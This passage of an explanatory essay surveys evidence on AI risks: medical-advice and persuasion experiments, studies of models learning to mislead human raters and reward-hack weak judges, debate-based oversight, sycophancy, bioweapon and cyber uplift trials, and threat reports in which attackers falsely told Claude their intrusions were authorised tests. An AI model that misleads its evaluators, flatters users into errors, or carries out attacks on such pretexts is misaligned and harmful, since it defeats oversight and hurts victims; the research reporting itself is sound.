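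The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each had a language model to consult: GPT-4o, Meta's open-weight Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers, and no one gave more than two.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

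| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario directly | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Using a model made participants worse at naming a relevant condition. They named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their final answers, while the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half. Using a model also didn't make participants better at deciding what to do. They chose the best action about 43 per cent of the time with or without a model, while the models on their own chose it 56.3 per cent of the time on average.

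Some of the knowledge never came up because people left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the opening message in 16 left out necessary information. Users added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Doctors interview patients partly because a patient may not know which symptoms matter.

More of the knowledge was lost after the model supplied it. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39 per cent were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to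 seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the doctors' text already contained the details that mattered. Participants were also healthy people paid £2.25, and someone with a real headache might try harder. Newer models may ask better questions than these ones from 2024, but high exam scores wouldn't show that they do, because the 2024 models sometimes scored over 80 per cent on medical exam questions about a topic on which participants using them scored under 20 per cent.

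Medical training doesn't remove the problem. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The participants in the medical experiment wanted the truth and had to recognise it, but persuasion only requires that the listener be convinced. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against competitive and professional persuaders. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study.

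Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then had a text conversation with a model or a human persuader, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic, and the persuasive effect is the difference from that group.

| Persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
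|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000 in prizes. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Among people who at first opposed the assigned position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

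Coaching helped the debaters very little. Forty-three of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their own past conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The coached debaters caught up only when the researchers limited the AI to about that length and speed. The number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The AI's advantage apparently came more from quantity than from eloquence.

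The rules of the experiment probably increased that advantage. Nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner has a file of prepared answers and would make more claims per minute than these debaters did.

To measure behaviour as well as opinion, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain.

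The effects had faded when the researchers surveyed the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous.

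### More claims, but less accurate ones

The same group had already studied what makes political chatbots persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people talk to 19 models about 707 issues. The best strategy, having the model supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the listener's views or background, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

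Models were less accurate when they argued by concentrating on information. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o did this, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims look like a by-product of making so many claims. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt they had been lied to.

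When people cannot check what a model tells them, a malicious operator can benefit from knowledge he doesn't have. Suppose a man wants a town to oppose a new vaccination clinic. He may know no more about vaccines than the residents do. But he has already chosen his conclusion and only needs the residents to accept it, whereas a patient who consults a model must pick out the right answer. The model supplies the man's arguments and answers the residents' objections. He doesn't have to check any of it, because the residents mostly can't check it either, and a false claim does him little harm if nobody notices.

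Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot to persuade people doesn't need one of the best models. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model more persuasive, raising its effect from about six points to nine. That matched the effect of a much larger commercial model from the previous year.

Honest people can use the same methods. A health service, for example, could have its own model answer the residents' questions, which might cancel the malicious operator's advantage. But if persuasion depends on the number of claims and hardly at all on their accuracy, there is no particular reason to expect the truthful side to win.

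### From the laboratory to elections and fraud

The experiments measured the effect on people who had agreed to a conversation. Outside a paid study, few people will spend 14 minutes discussing planning policy with a stranger's chatbot. If one voter in 50 did, and the full lasting effect of 1.9 points carried over to votes, the overall vote would shift by about 0.04 points, which could decide only an extremely close race. A rival campaign using AI might cancel even that shift.

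This calculation could be too low if people regularly talk politics with chatbots and the effects accumulate, though nobody knows whether they do. It could also be too high, because the experiments concerned policies that many people have no firm view on, and a voter's attachment to a party may be much harder to shift. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their persuaders were strangers to the audience, while much real persuasion happens between people who know each other.

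The laboratory results are more worrying for fraud than for elections. A thief can make a living from one victim in several thousand, whereas a politician needs many votes. And although the effect fades, a victim who regrets a payment a week later has already made it.

The donation result shows that AI can get people to part with small sums for a good cause, but it would be rash to estimate fraud losses from it. Giving a researcher's pound to a famous charity is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger, and participants had chosen to join a study and had no reason to suspect a trick. On the other hand, a scammer can keep up a conversation for weeks, while the experiment allowed minutes. Records of real scams are better evidence of fraud losses.

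### Judges who know less than the model

Companies have a version of the same problem when they train models. They ask people to rate answers and adjust the model to produce more like the ones rated highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the training rewards both. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers about a long text and solutions to programming tasks. Although nobody had intended the model to mislead, training on human approval made it better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent for the text and 18.3 per cent for the programs.

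Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Testing these methods requires questions with known answers, so researchers usually create the knowledge gap artificially. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave models a science fiction story and hid it from the judges, who had to choose between two answers to a question about it. In some trials, a single model advised the judge and argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. In others, two models debated, each defending one answer. In both kinds of trial, the models could show the judge quotations that software had checked against the story.

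| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues made the single adviser more persuasive, AI judges did worse, because the adviser's advantage grew most when it was arguing for the wrong answer. Making both debaters more persuasive helped the judges. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can challenge a false claim. This gives the truth an advantage it lacked in the political conversations, where people heard only one side.

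*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* is a weak model of the future because its judges lacked only a text, and checked quotations can fill that gap quite well. Judges who have all the evidence but can't follow it are harder to help, and debate has had mixed results in such cases. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to these cases in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people about scientific and technical subjects outside their expertise, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy with a single adviser ended at about 50 per cent.

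That is encouraging as a correction of false beliefs, but people were still wrong about four times in ten after hearing both sides, and a coin toss would be right half the time. The study split 507 participants across five experiments, so each result rests on roughly a hundred people. Combining several people's answers and giving confident ones more weight raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Confidence deserved some weight, because people who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time.

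Debate helped AI judges less consistently in the same experiments. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72 to 48 per cent. This matters because companies increasingly use models to judge other models, which is much cheaper than paying people to do it.

### Critics written by machine

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and defend it. A second copy of that model could then agree or object, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. It helped only when the critic was better than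 the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections instead of simply accepting them. The patients who couldn't choose between a model's suggestions would presumably have struggled with a critic's objections too.

Model-written critiques can help people too. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although they sometimes described flaws that didn't exist. Errors in scientific papers are harder to find. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a 2025 benchmark of 91 errors in published papers, all confirmed by the papers' authors. No model found more than 21.1 per cent of them, and at most 6.1 per cent of any model's objections matched a known error. Even with the best model on that second measure, a scientist would have had to read about 16 objections for each confirmed error. Newer models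 would probably do better, but a long list of objections is of little use to a reader who can't evaluate them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind added a critic to a model's training. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions and set its reward without seeing the right answers. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the model's true accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6. Training against the real answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed almost half the gap. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, the critic won nearly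 every argument by writing at length, and the judge mistook length for correctness.

These methods protect people only when someone has an interest in presenting the opposing argument. A company can build a critic into its training, and a careful patient can ask another model for objections, but a fraudster will not provide a critic to the people they are deceiving.

### Agreement with the user's mistakes

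In all these cases the danger is that a person accepts a better-informed model's claims. Sycophancy is a separate failure, in which the model's answer shifts toward the user's opinion. If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model may agree even though it would have answered "Canberra" to a neutral question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with a false belief 63.7 per cent of the time, averaged over seven model families. Rates ranged from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

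When a model sycophantically agrees with a user's mistake, the right answer is often still in its weights. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a small set of components through which a user's opinion influences the model's answer. When they disabled these components, sycophancy fell substantially and factual accuracy hardly changed. Hallucination is different because the model may never have learned the fact.

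Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that the components that make a model defer to users also help it take in new information generally, which is a reason for companies to be cautious about disabling them. A woman who tells a chatbot that she is allergic to penicillin wants its advice to take that into account. The two findings are compatible, since a model could keep its general knowledge and still become worse at using what people tell it. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a model may change its answer because it was unsure to begin with, which is sometimes reasonable.

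Having a model reason before it answers does not reliably prevent sycophancy. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that reasoning made three models less likely to shift from a correct answer to uncertainty, but more likely to adopt the user's mistake when they had been uncertain at first.

Users cannot easily notice any of this. People trust sycophantic models more and rate them as less biased, according to *A Rational Analysis*. *SWAY* (2026) cites evidence that such models make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. It also cites a finding that models are much less sycophantic when people ask a question than when they state a belief, which suggests a partial defence. Someone worried about a headache would do better to describe it and ask what could cause it than to say it is probably stress.

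Sycophancy may occasionally hinder a malicious user, because a model that endorses his mistaken assumption leaves him with a plan that won't work. But this is weak protection, since he can find out what went wrong and try again.

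## What experiments show about help to malicious users

To measure uplift, researchers give two groups the same task, one with a model and the other with only the internet. The uplift is the first group's success rate minus the second's. If 30% succeed with the model and 25% succeed without it, the uplift is five percentage points, even if the model's answers were impressive.

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio instead, which can mislead. A success rate triples whether it rises from 1 to 3 per cent or from 30 to 90 per cent, but the first rise adds two successes per hundred attempts and the second adds sixty. Two extra successes in a hundred may still matter a great deal if each could start an epidemic.

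### Marginal risk in six steps

Subtracting one success rate from another leaves out everything that happens outside the experiment, including what defenders do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a fuller comparison, called marginal risk, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed it for open-weight models, but it works for any model. Phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that seems to come from someone the victim trusts, is a convenient example.

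1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A lone swindler and a foreign intelligence service both send phishing emails, but in quite different ways.
2. Establish how much risk there is already. Criminals sent convincing phishing emails long before chatbots existed.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences. If a filter stops a message whoever wrote it, better prose adds little.
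5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example about how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that the gaps didn't make the studies wrong, but meant the studies couldn't show an added risk by themselves. They then analysed two cases and concluded that open-weight models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, because tools for this already existed and defenders used them too. But they found that the models added considerably to the danger from fake sexual images of real people, because the models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and good defences were hard to find.

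The first of those conclusions dates from February 2024 and relied partly on the absence of known cases, so it needs checking against the attacks that companies have recorded since. The framework's results also depend on what the model is compared with, and it allows several baselines, including other models. If each new model is compared only with the last publicly downloadable one, every release may look almost harmless even though ten releases together add a great deal of risk. The framework only partly addresses this weakness.

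### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best experiment on the fourth step comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study run in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks imitated producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, but with materials chosen for their safety.

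The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous topics turned off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Result | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
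| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The first row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, but it supports only limited conclusions. If one more person with a model had succeeded, the groups would have tied at five each. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant under the trial's own statistical test, which is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter (a ratio of 0.24), multiplying it by 2.62, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size, with so few successes, had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

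The trial is more informative about how many novices succeed at all. Before the results came out, a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected success rates of 12 per cent with the internet and 27 per cent with models. At those rates, about nine people in the internet group and 21 in the model group would have succeeded, instead of five and four. A standard calculation from four successes in 77 puts the true rate with models between about 2 and 13 per cent. So models might still have doubled a novice's chances, but well under a quarter of novices could finish with their help.

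Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the probability that models helped at all at 85.5 per cent. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which is normally a reason for some suspicion, but other versions of the calculation produced broadly similar pooled estimates.

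Models helped most clearly with growing cells, a task the model group finished about six days sooner. More of the model group also succeeded at it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session (51 of 64 with models, 40 of 64 without). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group succeeded. Eight weeks was too short to show whether someone with a year to spend would turn that head start into a finished project or get stuck at the same place a little earlier.

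Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, those with models came to find them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team over a year, according to a commentary by one of the people who ran it. The commentary was published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Developers launched four new leading models while the trial was running. Evidence from such trials will therefore nearly always be about models that are no longer the best. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September of that year, still relied on this trial of mid-2025 models for its main evidence about laboratory work. Smaller experiments add little. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source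 of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory work. The company saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for a model to help.

### Plans on paper

Newer experiments on planning have given more alarming results, but older ones did not. RAND, an American research organisation, published an exercise in 2024 in which teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 15 teams and no significant uplift. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in 64 per cent of such exercises. With 15 teams, the exercise could have missed a substantial effect, and its models date from 2023.

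Anthropic later ran trials with a similar design. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts marked the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 without its safeguards scored 42 per cent, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Anthropic regards this as evidence that models improved between 2023 and 2025. That is probably right, but the trials also differed in that RAND's teams used models that refused some requests, while Anthropic had removed the refusals.

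These trials were small, with eight to ten people in each group according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic was also testing its own product, although outside experts did the marking. The score of 63 per cent may sound closer to success than it was, because every participant with Claude Opus 4 made critical errors. Marks for each section are added together, so a plan can score well despite an early mistake that would ruin a real project, however well the later stages were done.

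Later models seem to have reduced such errors. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's assessment of the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.5. No one produced a complete protocol. These figures are second-hand, and Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, which suggests a good deal of chance variation. In a separate trial about catastrophic scenarios, the assessors found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

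### Tests of virology

The exams that earlier showed how much models know mostly avoided dangerous subjects, but the Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to them. Virologists wrote its questions about practical problems in laboratory work, such as an experiment that has gone wrong for no obvious reason. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, of which 172 require an image, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The report also notes that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, but not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

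Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on this test, even though they answered questions within their own specialities and could look things up. Each question asks for all the correct statements in a list, and an answer with any mistake scores nothing. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of the experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives 48.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Section 2* gives 57.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

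Uplift depends on whether a user can get the answer out of a model, so the model's own score doesn't measure it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore tested novices at a computer on eight sets of biosecurity questions and tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the most demanding. The tests on virology and human pathogens show the pattern best.

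| Who answered | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | 31.0% |

Novices with models beat experts without them on both tests. Zhang and colleagues state that models made novices "4.16× more accurate" across all eight sets, and other writers have repeated the phrase. The figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. That is still a large uplift, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, lies well above 1.

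However, only ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 did the programming tasks. Some of the ten had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice would lack. Even so, they often scored lower with models than a model did alone. On a test of molecular biology, they got 25.3 per cent with models, while the best model alone got 49.2 per cent. As in the medical experiment, people failed to use some of the model's knowledge in their answers.

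The model group had no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology task for which the researchers had supplied the central scientific paper. It scored 53.4 per cent, while the internet group scored 58.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models usually help people find the right source, so they add little once people have it. This is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers accidentally omitted part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. If the explanation is correct, much of the uplift on written tests comes from faster and better searching.

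### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

Novices using mid-2025 models could beat experts on written tests, but models made little visible difference to how many novices finished the core work in a laboratory. Part of the explanation is that the tests had clear questions, phrased by experts in technical language, which novices could give to a model unchanged. In the laboratory, novices had to work out what to ask. A participant who sees that his cells look odd may not know which feature matters, how to describe it, or whether anything is wrong.

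A novice may also be unable to recognise a bad answer. In one laboratory task, participants had to choose the right genetic material and supplies, and the models often got these wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. An expert might have noticed the errors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies.

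Some of what a biologist knows is also hard to put into words. Anthropic gives the example of the subtle visual cues an experienced worker uses to judge when a reaction is ready. This tacit knowledge would explain why participants preferred YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work. But tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many experts assumed. More than half of the internet group grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

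The laboratory trial may also have underestimated how much models can help someone who uses them well. METR points out that 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, although pictures might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. A determined attacker would have months to practise and might have colleagues, but would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain supplies, which the researchers did for their participants.

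The trial is therefore weak evidence about trained biologists, who need less help and can make better use of it. METR says in its commentary that studies of expert teams are needed but will be much harder to run, partly because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. For now, the evidence on the people who might be most dangerous consists mainly of written plans.

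### How small gains multiply

A modest uplift at each stage can become a large one over a whole project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five steps, that success at one does not affect the chance of success at another, and that a novice has a 50 per cent chance at each. If a model makes each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 70 per cent. The chance of completing all five is the product of the separate chances, so the overall gain is

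1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at each step | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of completing all five | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| The same, if the fifth step has a 2% chance and the model cannot help with it | 0.125% | 0.48% |

In the last row, the model multiplies the overall chance of success by almost four, but the chance is still below 0.5 per cent. Even a model that made the first four steps certain could not raise it above 2 per cent. A model's effect therefore depends heavily on which steps it helps with. Better advice about a step that most people can already manage changes the overall chance little if nearly everyone fails the next one.

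The five-step calculation probably exaggerates, because the steps of a real project are not independent: a careful person tends to do well at several of them. By the same arithmetic, a gain of 1.4 on each of three core tasks should have given Hong and colleagues an overall gain of about 2.7. In their pooled analysis, they estimated only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The models also helped more with some tasks than with others. Slightly fewer people finished the task that required the right genetic material with models than without, and that task was necessary to complete the core sequence.

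Uplift in a laboratory is also only one part of the danger from an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future repeat of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Presumably they thought that other obstacles would remain, or that few of the people who gained the ability would want to use it. Such outbreaks have hardly ever happened, so there is little to check these judgments against.

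### A simulated attack on a company network

Computer attacks are also chains of steps, but an agent can carry out every step itself. The UK AI Security Institute tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the institute's data, explains that an agent must complete 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. Each agent gets five attempts and may process up to 100 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes) in each attempt.

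This tests what an agent can do alone. Unlike the biology trials, it has no comparison group of people attempting the same attack with ordinary tools, so it cannot measure uplift directly. It is most relevant to a malicious user without technical skill who leaves everything to the agent. Partial progress, which the test credits by milestone, may matter more for a skilled user. An agent that stops after the seventh of nine milestones has stolen nothing, but a competent criminal could perhaps continue from there.

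LeCun's point about accumulating errors applies to such a chain, although agents can often retry. Without retries, an agent with a 95 per cent chance of completing each of the 32 steps would finish the attack about 19 per cent of the time, and one with a 98 per cent chance would finish it about 52 per cent of the time. A slight improvement in a model could therefore make an attack that usually fails succeed more than half the time.

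The range has no active defenders. In a well-run company, somebody may notice unusual traffic, disconnect a machine, or change a stolen password halfway through the attack. If defenders had a 3 per cent chance of noticing each step, an attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed 38 per cent of the time. An agent with a 98 per cent chance of completing each step would succeed without being caught about 20 per cent of the time. Retrying would help it less than on the range, because every failed attempt would give defenders another chance to notice.

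A good result on the range is therefore weak evidence that an agent could rob a bank that has a full-time security team, but better evidence that it could attack a small firm or a school where nobody watches the network at night. Agents also broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, so the absence of defenders is not the only thing that makes such attacks possible.

### Phishing and the choice of comparison

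Phishing is easier to study than biology or network attacks, because researchers can send people harmless messages and count who clicks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment in which an automated AI system gathered public information about each person and wrote the message. Fifty-four per cent of recipients clicked, about the same as for messages written by human experts. The rate for ordinary phishing messages was 12 per cent.

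How much AI helps here depends on the attacker. A thief who would otherwise have sent ordinary messages raises his click rate by 42 percentage points. An expert gets no extra clicks, but he saves the time he would have spent researching each victim and can approach many more people. Forecasts from 2022 treated AI that matched human experts as an optimistic case, and assumed that experts would get a click rate of only 30 per cent.

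AI systems could do this well before language models. *Toward Risk Thresholds* also describes an experiment published in 2018, in which a much simpler system chose its targets and wrote messages based on their social media posts. Between 30 and 66 per cent of people clicked, nearly three times the rate for traditional attacks. The experiments are too different to compare their results directly, but the 2018 result suggests that some of the danger existed before chatbots, and that choosing the right person and topic may matter as much as fluent writing.

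More recent studies have asked people to judge messages instead of trying to deceive them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026), one group judged emails written by a language model, and another group with similar knowledge of phishing judged phishing emails from APWG, an anti-phishing industry body. The AI-written emails scored higher for realism, 4.17 to 3.77, and people tended to find the more personal ones less suspicious.

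*Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing messages. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated them 60.2 on average for how convincing they were, and in 36.9 per cent of cases they chose the option of opening the link. The most personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalised. In the political experiments, by contrast, tailoring an argument to the listener made little difference. This may be because a personal detail makes the sender of a phishing message seem genuine, but only makes a political argument more relevant.

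The September study included no messages written by people, so it measures how well AI-written phishing works but not how much AI adds. Its participants also only said what they would do with a message researchers showed them. People may be warier when they know they are in a study than when they are busy at work, so the true success rate could be higher. It could also be much lower, because many phishing messages never reach an inbox, and a person who clicks has not yet lost any money.

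## What malicious users have done with language models

The participants in the laboratory trials and phishing experiments didn't want to hurt anyone, so evidence about malicious users comes mainly from threat reports, which AI companies publish after they find criminals, spies or propagandists among their users. The reports describe real victims but seldom name them, and the companies decide which cases to include and have a commercial interest in protecting their products.

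The early reports described fairly modest help. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models, mostly to translate documents, draft phishing messages and correct code. OpenAI thought GPT-4 gave such groups little that existing tools did not. In January 2025 Google similarly said that state-backed hackers were working faster with its Gemini models but had not gained new abilities.

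### From drafting messages to running break-ins

By the summer of 2025, at least one criminal had handed over much more of the work to a language model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone who used Claude Code, an agent for programmers, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The criminal set the goal and wrote standing instructions, which falsely described the attacks as authorised security tests. The agent searched for vulnerable organisations, helped break into them, copied their files, and studied their finances to work out how much each could pay. It also wrote the ransom notes, with most demands between $75,000 and $500,000. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not report how much, if anything, the victims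 paid.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that used Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group wanted intelligence from about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its operators picked the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value, waiting for approval at a few important points. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

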